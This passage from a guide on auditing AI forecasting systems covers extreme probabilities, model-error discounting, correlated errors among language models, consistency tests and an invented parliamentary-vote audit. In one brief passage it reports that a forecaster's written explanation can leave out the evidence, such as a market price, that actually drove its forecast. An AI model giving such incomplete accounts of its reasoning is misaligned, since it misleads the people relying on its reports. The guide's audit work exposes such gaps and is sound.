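None of this is strong evidence about treaties. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo imagined the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo's technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves, mostly came true, but his political and cultural ones, such as an internet split into ideological camps, mostly didn't. Nardo writes that nobody can predict by extending a graph whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. This weakens Alexander's second reason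 for discounting the treaty forecasts, because the experts he trusts built their record by forecasting technology.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises a different doubt about AI forecasters. It quotes Good Judgment's head, Warren Hatch, calling machines "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing. But a person who starts from base rates also looks backward. The same article reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Leading systems had matched the benchmark by July 2026, so even the superforecasters' date may have been too late.

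An error about technology can still affect a political forecast. Suppose a system puts the chance of a frightening AI accident before the deadline at 30%, and gives the treaty a 5% chance if the accident happens and a 0.3% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for the treaty is then 1.7%. If AI advances faster than the forecast assumes and the real chance of an accident is 60%, the forecast should be 3.1%. Before accepting an AI system's treaty forecast, a reader can therefore ask what it assumes about AI progress.

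### Forecasts of human extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from near zero to near certainty. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. Yudkowsky and others think extinction is almost certain if companies use anything like current methods to build AI far more capable than people, because they expect the AI's goals to differ from ours and expect no second chance to correct it.

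People with opposite views of AI risk can each find comparison cases that support them. Someone worried about AI can point to species that died out after a more capable one arrived, while a sceptic can point out that no new technology has wiped out humanity. But anyone alive to check would find no past human extinction, however dangerous technology was. The absence of extinctions is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than an absence of bridge collapses would be, because people survive to record bridge collapses.

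The method of calculation can also change the estimate. Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at about 1.6%, while the contest it was written for had discussed a range of 7% to 35%. Bates argued that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain of steps are very uncertain. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The combined probability is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the median is 9% but the average is 25%. For a single decision, the average is the right figure, so a low median shouldn't reassure anyone by itself. High estimates can be weak too, because if extinction requires five separate steps, a 95% forecast needs about 99% confidence in each.

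Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They accept that most unusual events have some usable comparison cases. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro, a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency changes. They think human extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past to have such cases. There is also no theory to calculate from, whereas for asteroids physics links the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. That leaves personal judgement, and in the tournament the estimates of the upper quarter of AI experts were at least 100 times those of the lower quarter of superforecasters.

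They think a track record can't settle the matter, because exaggerated estimates of rare events barely affect it. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. If the two answer different questions, showing that the first is better takes about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. If both answer the same questions, most of the random variation cancels, and the number falls to roughly 100,000 with either score, of which about 1,000 would concern events less likely than 1%. That is still far more than anyone has, and skill on those events might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

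The available records don't help much either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found that most old ones were too vague to check or gave no probability. One from 1964, for example, was for "general immunization" by 2000.

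Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly political. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number it can't justify to them, and that it should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, so policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about probability and still reject their view that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

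*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probability forecasts because they let people see who predicts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios and other kinds of advice. The forecasts work best for nearer events, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about those. They accept a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defines this as passing certain graduate exams. They think that definition is too weak to matter for policy.

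### Compare three classes

Kahneman, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), advised choosing more than one reference class and looking at the statistics for all of them. If they roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder. Three classes are usually enough to reveal a disagreement. A reader should choose them before looking at the AI forecaster's number, and at least one should come from somebody who expects a different answer. Each class needs the same deadline as the question and a written rule for what belongs in it, applied to failures as well as successes.

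For the treaty, the invented counts give a range of 0.5% to 8.3%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting any single figure. If the three classes had given 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.8%, a forecast of 1% would have been easy to accept. With the wider range, the system's explanation for a 1% forecast should include an argument for preferring the classes with lower rates.

A forecast outside the range needs specific evidence. Starting from the middle comparison class, at 1.9%, reaching 20% takes evidence 13 times as likely with a treaty as without one, and falling to 0.1% takes evidence about 20 times as likely without a treaty as with one. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* mentions a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of AI companies called for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. If such a statement is three times as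 likely in a world heading for a treaty as in one that isn't, it raises 1.9% to 5.6%, still within the range. The opening of formal talks between the two governments on inspecting data centres could justify a forecast above the range, and a Chinese law against any foreign monitoring could justify one below it. Evidence counts only once, so a reader who chose the class of shared scares because of a recent accident can't raise the probability again for the same accident.

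## Allow for the chance that the method is wrong

An AI forecaster can choose sensible comparison cases and still go wrong elsewhere, for example by misreading a date or trusting a theory that doesn't apply. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability leaves this risk out. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives only the chance if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

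P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound).

An argument is sound, in their sense, if its theory and model are accurate enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. In a forecast of a treaty vote, the theory might be that legislators follow their parties, the model might be an estimate of how many will rebel, and the calculation might be a count of votes and remaining days. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, given that the parts before it are, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being sound (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) and about a 3% chance of being unsound.

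Suppose this method gives the treaty a 99.9% chance, and the treaty would have a 70% chance if the method were unsound. The overall probability is

0.999 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.990, or 99.0%.

The forecast has dropped by less than one percentage point, but the risk of failure has risen tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. About nine-tenths of that risk now comes from the method being wrong. The same doubt would lower a 90% forecast only to 89.4%. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) used the same split to show that a small chance of a wrong model can move a probability only slightly. A 3% chance can move it by three percentage points at most, which matters far more at 99.9% than at 60%.

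The formula also shows how reliable a method has to be. This table assumes that the method gives 100% when it is sound.

| Overall probability | Highest chance of unsoundness if the event would then have a 50% chance | Highest chance of unsoundness if the event would then have a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

If an unsound method would mean a 50% chance of the event, an overall forecast of 99.9% requires the chance that the method is unsound to be at most 0.2%. That limit assumes the method gives 100% when sound. Few methods do, so in practice the limit is lower. For a method that gives 99.95% when sound, it is about 0.1%.

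### What to believe if the method fails

Alexander made a similar argument in an earlier essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. Website staff swap two candidates' numbers by mistake more often than that, so most of the incumbent's real chance of losing comes from the possibility that the forecast contains such an error.

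One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the forecast too low. Alexander replies that people need strong evidence to move far from their initial belief. A flawed model is weak evidence, so finding a flaw should move them back towards that belief. If someone hallucinated an angel who gave the incumbent the same odds, nobody would accept the number just because it was as likely to be too low as too high. Ord and colleagues add that when a forecast is extreme, almost any other value is less extreme.

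If the method is unsound, the probability to use is the one a reader would have given without it, which is often a base rate. Alexander starts his imaginary election at 50%, but notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time.

Readers should not apply this discount twice. A long record in which events given 99% happened 99% of the time already reflects the system's usual misreadings and bad theories, but a number from a single argument or simulation does not. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's probability "by my lights" from their probability "all things considered", and generally favours publishing the first because other people can combine it more easily. A published 99.9% could be either kind. Extremising a model's forecast can also cancel an allowance for unknowns that the forecast already includes.

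### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety study put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

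The safety case did contain a flaw, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, for the same reason that humanity's survival is. But their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a reader who finds an error has to ask how likely the event is without the argument.

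Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would not produce dangerous black holes. They expected any black holes to evaporate at once. If that was wrong, black holes could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge, which seemed unlikely. If both expectations were wrong, black holes capable of quickly consuming the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. One of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Three arguments give much stronger support than one would, but nobody can be that sure they contain no mistake.

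Ord and colleagues considered a risk to 6.5 billion lives, with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. They calculated that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flawed argument would be tolerable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low number. Someone who thinks physics experiments almost never threaten planets could reasonably give a much lower probability. The formula can't settle this disagreement, because it takes that probability as an input.

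### How often careful work contains errors

The other input, the chance that an argument is unsound, is a little easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is a lower limit on serious errors, since journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody notices. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, as did about 88% of audited spreadsheets.

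Many of these errors are harmless. Most of those in the two journals came from rounding or copying, so 11% is not the chance that a paper's conclusion is wrong. But given these figures, 0.2% looks very demanding for a political forecast, which usually relies on less well-tested theories than physics does. The Princeton Election Consortium's 98–99% for Clinton in 2016, for example, depended on one assumption about polling error.

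### Why 0% and 100% are special

Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A forecaster who starts at 0% will therefore stay there whatever the evidence. Lindley proposed a rule against giving 0% to any possibility, and named it after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

The rule also applies to the assumptions behind moderate forecasts. Lindley describes a scientist who is certain that each digit in a sequence has an independent 50% chance of being a one. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one.

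Lindley exempts logic from his rule against probabilities of 0 and 1, because a long and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π. Alexander allows no exception, because mathematicians have overturned many accepted proofs. Ye and colleagues gave their AI forecaster a version of Lindley's rule, with an exception for outcomes that are "truly impossible or certain". This exception is risky because a forecaster that mistakes an open question for a settled one will wrongly apply it.

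Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* reaches a similar conclusion by expressing probabilities as odds. Each tenfold increase in the odds takes the same amount of evidence, so reaching 100% would take an infinite amount. In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), he interprets 99.9999% as a claim that someone could make a million statements, each equally likely to be true, and get about one wrong. Making one statement a minute for eight hours a day, they would need nearly six years to finish.

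This is a good test of confidence in a political argument, but some people can pass it easily. For example, in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone could predict that each ticket will lose and be wrong exactly once.

### Extreme forecasts with good reasons behind them

Doubts about the method hardly change the odds in a lottery. In Alexander's example, Bob is one of a billion players. Someone may have rigged the draw, but we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance remains one in a billion. But if the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the prize, and that counts as winning, that possibility could account for most of Bob's chance.

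A near deadline can also justify an extreme forecast when an event needs many steps. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and then from three-quarters of the states. The fastest ratification by the states, in 1971, took about 100 days. A forecaster can therefore safely give less than a 0.1% chance that an amendment nobody has introduced yet will take effect within a month.

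Without the deadline, the number of steps is weaker evidence than it seems. If five steps are independent and each has a 20% chance, the chance that all five succeed is about 0.03%. But if success at the first step makes each later one 80% likely, perhaps because the same party controls them all, the chance is about 8%.

Fixed rules can rule out an event almost completely. The US Constitution requires presidents to be at least 35, so a forecaster can be nearly certain that a 30-year-old won't take office next month. Most of the remaining risk is that the forecaster has misread the question or has the person's date of birth wrong.

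### The trouble with moving everything towards 50%

Moving every forecast towards 50% to allow for model error produces impossible totals when only one of many outcomes can happen. Suppose 20 people are competing for a party's nomination, and a model gives the favourite 81% and the other 19 people 1% each. A reader thinks there is a 3% chance that the model is unsound, and gives every candidate 50% in that case. The favourite falls to 80.1% and the others rise to about 2.5% each, so the probabilities now add up to 127%.

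The reader's mistake is using 50% for the case where the model is unsound. If the reader knows nothing else, each candidate should get 5% in that case. The favourite then has 78.7%, the others have about 1.1% each, and the total is 100%.

Capping forecasts can cause the same problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) kept its yes-or-no forecasts between 5% and 95%. If a system applied those limits to 20 separate questions about these candidates, its forecasts would add up to 176%.

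Using 50% also exaggerates the risk of rare events. Suppose a system gives a 0.1% chance of a coup in a stable country, and coups happen in 0.5% of comparable cases. If there is a 3% chance that the method is unsound, using the base rate for that possibility raises the forecast to only 0.11%, while using 50% raises it to 1.6%.

### Signs that an extreme forecast is warranted

| Good sign | Warning sign | Can an outsider check? |
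|---|---|---|
| A law or a physical set-up nearly settles the result | One leader could change the rule | Yes, by reading the rules |
| The remaining steps take longer than the time left | The system multiplied the steps as if they were unrelated | Yes, from the calendar and the system's explanation |
| The base rate is already extreme | The whole forecast depends on one long argument | Usually, from public records |
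| The method also gives accurate forecasts of similar but more common events | Its successes were on easy or unrelated questions | Only with the full record |
| The probability hardly changes under other reasonable assumptions | A small change in one assumption moves it a lot | Only if the developer publishes the model or reruns it |
| Separate arguments from separate evidence agree | The arguments share sources or a language model | Partly, because developers rarely disclose all their training data |

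An outsider can often confirm an extreme forecast from public rules, dates and records, but a forecast that depends on a long argument about what a government wants is much harder to check. If the developer won't help, it is reasonable to allow a few per cent for the chance that the method is unsound.

### One mistake in several AI forecasters

A second argument reduces the risk of error if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose three AI forecasters each have a 3% chance of being unsound. If their failures are independent, all three will be unsound only about once in 37,000 cases. But if a shared cause accounts for one percentage point of each forecaster's 3%, all three will be unsound about 1% of the time. In the treaty example, their agreement would then raise the overall probability only from 99.0% to 99.6%.

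*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Three forecasts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size.

This correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each event was the same for every model. When an unlikely event happens, even good forecasters miss in the same direction. If two people forecast events that happen half the time by choosing unrelated random numbers, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

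All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Spiro suggests that the models learned from much of the same text, that training on human ratings taught them similar habits, and that their designs are alike. The models were old and could not search for information, so the exact figures may not apply to current AI forecasters.

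Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with outcomes, because models can be wrong in different ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

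Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic found a similar pattern when they looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination included both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the others, even though it ranked only third by itself. The test was small, so the ranking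 is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Different models can still share an error if they read the same material. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that agents with identical evidence make nearly identical errors, which averaging can't cancel, and proposes giving each agent a different part of the evidence. Xu and colleagues want evaluations to report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. Developers could also report both to readers with each forecast.

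## Run the audit

An auditor runs the checks in a fixed order and records every result, so that nobody can quietly leave out the awkward results. A regulator can demand documents and a buyer can require access in the contract, while an editor may have only an afternoon and a public website to work from. All three can follow the same order and note the steps they couldn't complete.

Every step below uses the same invented example. An AI forecaster gives a 99.5% chance that a government will survive a confidence vote in parliament on 12 March. Its developer says the system has made 180 earlier forecasts above 99% and that only two were wrong.

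### Save the forecast before the event

The auditor first needs a copy of the forecast that nobody can change later. For example, the developer can publish a hash of the forecast file, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so the developer can keep the forecast secret until the vote and still prove afterwards what it was.

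A hash doesn't prove that the developer hashed only one file. A developer could hash one file that gives the government 99.5% and another that gives it 0.5%, then reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, each entry in the developer's log should include the hash of the entry before it, and an outsider should hold the latest hash.

The saved file should contain the exact question, the rule for settling it, the time of the forecast and the result of each run before and after any adjustment. With the AIA Forecaster's formula, a published 99.5% would have been 95.5% before adjustment. In the invented case, the settlement rule is already a problem, because the question settles as "yes" only if the government wins the vote on 12 March, so a postponement would count as a miss.

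The file should also name the model version that answered, which may differ from the one the developer requested. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested whether four language models could tell which of 675 past cancer trials had run to completion. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Google's service answered with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Finally, the auditor needs the system's inputs as they stood on the day of the forecast. The registry that Fezzi used replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the actual number once the trial ends. In trials that stopped early, the actual number was typically 47% of the plan, so a model reading today's registry page gets a strong hint about the outcome. A parliament's web page can change in the same way after a vote.

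### Get the whole log

The log must include withdrawn forecasts. The invented developer's log contains 184 forecasts above 99%, four of them withdrawn. The developer withdrew these four because a statistics office had stopped publishing the figures they depended on. The dates show that this happened before anyone knew the outcomes, so the auditor can reasonably leave them out. If the developer had withdrawn them after the outcomes were known, a cautious auditor would count all four as misses. Six misses in 184 would support a success rate of only about 93.7%, compared with 96.5% for two misses in 180.

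Even a developer who wants to be open can get the record wrong. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (2026), Elie Habib, founder of the monitoring service World Monitor, published a scorecard for its AI forecasts and promised that the forecasts would "keep their original probabilities forever". In October 2026, Habib added that an audit had found that the scorer used later probabilities for some forecasts, counted some more than once, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them. Habib warned readers that the published figures were unreliable.

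Each of these errors can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose that in February the invented system gave the government an 80% chance of surviving the vote, and on the eve of the vote it gave 99.5%. If the government survives, the first forecast has a Brier loss of 0.04 and the second a loss of 0.000025. Scoring only the second would hide how uncertain the system was while the forecast was still useful. Counting the second forecast twice would add another success to the record even though there was only one event.

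World Monitor's scorecard would have been little help in judging a 99.5% claim even without the errors. It contained 32 scored forecasts, none above 70%. The service had also voided 92 of its 124 resolved entries, mostly because the questions were too vague to judge. Publishing that number was good practice because readers can see how much of the record is missing.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has better records but a different weakness. The site grades public predictions about AI, keeps archived copies of its sources and dates every change to a verdict. Its history shows that in June 2026 it withdrew its grade for Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and in July it marked the prediction as wrong. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September came true, but the site chooses "the loudest" predictions, so this result is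 weak evidence about AI predictions in general.

### Ask the question in other ways

The auditor can test the system before the vote because the laws of probability link the answers to related questions. The auditor asks each question in a fresh session and gets these answers.

| Check | The system's answers | What the answers should satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 99% that a majority will back the government on 12 March | Equal to 99.5% |
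| Negated | 2.5% that the government will not survive the vote on 12 March | Equal to 0.5% |
| Split into exclusive outcomes | Wins 98%, loses 2%, resigns first 1%, no vote that day 2% | Add up to 100%, but the total is 103% |
| Later deadlines | Government falls by the end of March 2%, June 1%, December 8% | Never fall as the deadline moves back |

The reworded answer is close to the original forecast, though it implies twice the chance of failure. The negated answer is further off, implying five times the original chance. Rescaling the four outcomes to add up to 100% gives the government about a 95% chance of winning. The original 99.5% may not have accounted for a postponement.

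The deadline answers can't all be right either. A government that has fallen by March has also fallen by June, so June's probability must be at least as high as March's. A later deadline can't raise the probability of survival.

The auditor has to check that the questions are linked. The negated question must use the same settlement rule as the original, because "survives the vote" and "loses the vote" aren't opposites if the vote might not happen.

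Fresh sessions matter because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on sets of related ForecastBench questions. In separate chats, almost every pairing of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in only 10% of scenarios. Users usually ask questions separately, so separate chats are the fairer test.

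Failures were also common in earlier tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced ten tests of this kind. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation test 58% of the time and the rewording test 56% of the time. A failure meant an inconsistency at least as large as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

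That threshold is too loose for auditing extreme confidence. The measure behind it is stricter near 0% and 100%, but the invented system would still pass the negation test if it gave the event a 99.5% chance of happening and a 2.5% chance of not happening. An auditor should therefore compare the two chances of failure, 0.5% and 2.5%, rather than rely on a general pass mark.

Some inconsistencies are so large that they would show up at any threshold. In an example from Kotawala (2026), a model gave four mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, which total 250%. Three obvious remedies, including search and telling the model that the outcomes were exclusive, failed or made things worse.

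The audit's result also depends on how the developer reads a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a question and its negation, which should add up to 100%, missed that total by about 12 points when the model wrote them down and by 29 points when researchers calculated them from the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. The auditor should therefore test the version of the number that customers receive.

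Consistency varies far more between models than accuracy does. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns and calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against their answers. This profit ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. For the most consistent model, some irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased the guaranteed profit. Adding such a remark to the question about the government is another easy test.

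### Does repairing inconsistency help?

A developer whose forecaster fails these tests may offer to repair its forecasts. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read a group of related questions, along with a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers and reasoning, and revise the answers together. Before the repair, the forecaster's probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. The repair reduced this gap to about 7 points and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

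| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, but not trained to be consistent | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same, but without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the answers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

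Negative numbers are improvements. The second row shows that the accuracy gain didn't depend on training for consistency. Removing access to the forecaster's reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The last two methods achieved perfect consistency, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other made it worse. The full repair was more accurate than averaging ten runs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

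When answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't reveal which, so forcing them to agree can make a good forecast less accurate. If the government's true chance is 99.5% and one answer is already 99.5%, moving it to fit the answer to the negated question makes it worse. Even after the full repair, a typical gap of 7 points would be far too large to distinguish 99.5% from 95%, although gaps may be smaller for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

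Failing a consistency test is a reason to lower the figure, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes several of their tests. If the invented system had given matching answers to every question in the table, the auditor could only have said that these tests revealed no fault, and would have had no reason to raise the figure.

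### Repeat the runs and remove the market price

The auditor next runs the original question 20 times, and the answers range from 98% to 99.7%. The chance of failure is almost seven times as high at the bottom of that range (2%) as at the top (0.3%), though the range looks narrow.

Published tests of stability mostly use a coarser standard. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran one system five times on 50 Polymarket questions and calls the forecasts "highly stable", with an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. That much variation is acceptable for a 60% forecast, but it is eight times the 0.5% chance of failure that a 99.5% forecast leaves.

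Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *OracleProto* (2026), models gave the same wrong answer in all three trials on 10% to 20% of questions. Andrews and Sarkar's most consistent model gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, yet its answers to related questions conflicted, which repeating one question would not have revealed.

A system may give an extreme forecast because it gives them for most events. In Fezzi's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 for a constant forecast of 84%. The auditor should check what share of all the system's forecasts are above 99%, because such a forecast is not very informative if the system gives one for almost every event.

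The next test removes the market price. The invented system's prompt contained a price of 98 cents for a contract on the government's survival. The auditor deletes it, blocks betting sites and news stories that quote odds, and gets a median forecast of 97%. Then the auditor adds a false price of 80 cents to the prompt, and the forecast falls to 88%. The system relies on the price, although its written explanation mentions only the number of seats each party holds.

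Removing or altering one input at a time measures how that input affects the forecast. Reading the system's explanation is faster, but it can't replace this test. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* finds that a model's written reasoning can leave out the evidence that changed its forecast.

A system that relies on the market price also adds less to it. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined language-model forecasts with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Showing the models the outside forecast first roughly halved the improvement they could contribute. A buyer who already has the market price should therefore ask for a forecast made without it.

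### Test the record

The developer's 180 forecasts cover only 120 separate events, because the system updated its forecasts as events approached. The two misses concern different events. By the earlier sample-size method, 118 successes in 120 support a success rate of at least 94.8%, assuming that the events are independent. Only 30 of the events were parliamentary votes or changes of government. The forecasts for all 30 came true, but with so few events, the method supports only a rate of at least 90.5%.

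Tiwari and colleagues usefully report both the number of questions in their data (4,974) and the number of groups of related events those questions came from (4,119). If a developer reports only the number of questions, the auditor has to work out which ones are about related events.

The auditor also needs to separate live forecasts from backtests. Fezzi gave models the designs of past trials without titles or registry numbers, and the models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. A model that can identify a trial may also have learned its outcome in training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 at ranking trials in the main set and 0.65 at ranking trials that reached a final status after its training data ended. The two sets of trials differed, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. An auditor can run the same identification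 test by removing names and dates from old questions and asking the system to identify the events.

A record for one kind of question, or one version of a model, may not carry over to another. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested Claude and Qwen models on Polymarket questions without search. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and 0.208, and was slightly worse overall. The size of the difference on geopolitics is uncertain because there were only 34 such questions. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a new version will forecast as well as the old one.

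Comparing the record with a simple baseline shows how much of it took skill. In Li and colleagues' test, the four Claude models scored only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a constant forecast at the overall rate. For the invented system, the auditor tries the rule "nothing will change before the deadline". It gets 117 of the 120 events right, one fewer than the AI, so most of these events were easy to forecast.

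The market provides a harder comparison. Suppose it gave each of the 120 outcomes 97% while the AI gave each one 99.5%. By the earlier method for comparing rivals, the 120 events favour the market by about 1.8 to 1. If the auditor had treated all 180 forecasts as separate events, the repeats would have reversed the result, favouring the AI by about 2.6 to 1.

The system could still be useful even if it lost to the market. Tiwari and colleagues' best model had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, but combining the paper's models with those forecasts improved the forecasts by 3.35%. This is evidence for using the system as one source among several, but it doesn't justify accepting the system's 99.5%.

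### Decide beforehand what the result will mean

Before 12 March, the auditor should write down how much each result will count as evidence. If the government survives, the auditor can't conclude that 99.5% was right, because that result favours 99.5% over 95% by only 1.05 to 1. The record becomes 119 successes in 121 events, and the success rate it supports rises from 94.8% to 94.9%.

If the forecast misses, the result favours 95% over 99.5% by 10 to 1, and the rate the record supports falls to 93.7%. That is good reason to trust the system's next 99.5% less. The auditor should then look in the saved file for a cause, such as a misread date or settlement rule. If several legislators changed sides without warning, the auditor should ask why the system gave this such a low probability.

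As with elections, the margin of the vote gives extra evidence. Suppose the governing parties have a majority of 14 and the system expects them all to vote together. If the government wins by only two votes, six of its members probably changed sides, and two more would have brought it down. Such a narrow win suggests 99.5% was too high.

### Give one of three verdicts

| Verdict | When to give it |
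|---|---|
| Supported | The question is clear, the log is complete, the number survives the tests, and either the record or public facts justify it |
| Supported only to a lower figure | The question and log are good enough to use, but the tests or the record justify less than the system claims |
| Untestable | There is no dated copy, the log is missing or selective, or the question is too vague to settle |

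Few systems will be rated "supported" at 99.5% on their record alone, since that takes 598 straight successes. Public facts can sometimes justify the rating instead. If removing the government required two-thirds of parliament and the opposition held a fifth of the seats, the auditor could accept 99.5% from almost any source. But in the invented case, the government would be defeated if eight of its members changed sides, and no rule prevents that.

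The verdict on the invented claim is "supported only to about 95%". The record supports 94.8%, and the split into exclusive outcomes, including postponement, gives about 95%. The negated question and the run without market prices gave 97.5% and 97%, but those answers come from the system under audit and can't make up for a short record.

The verdict means that the developer has shown enough to justify 95% confidence, but not 99.5%. It doesn't mean that the government has a 5% chance of failing. Nor does the record rule out the developer's claim, because a system whose 99.5% forecasts were right 99.5% of the time would still have two or more misses in 120 events about 12% of the time. If the developer had refused to hand over the log, the verdict would have been "untestable", even if two misses in 180 sounded good.

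## Decide what to do with the number

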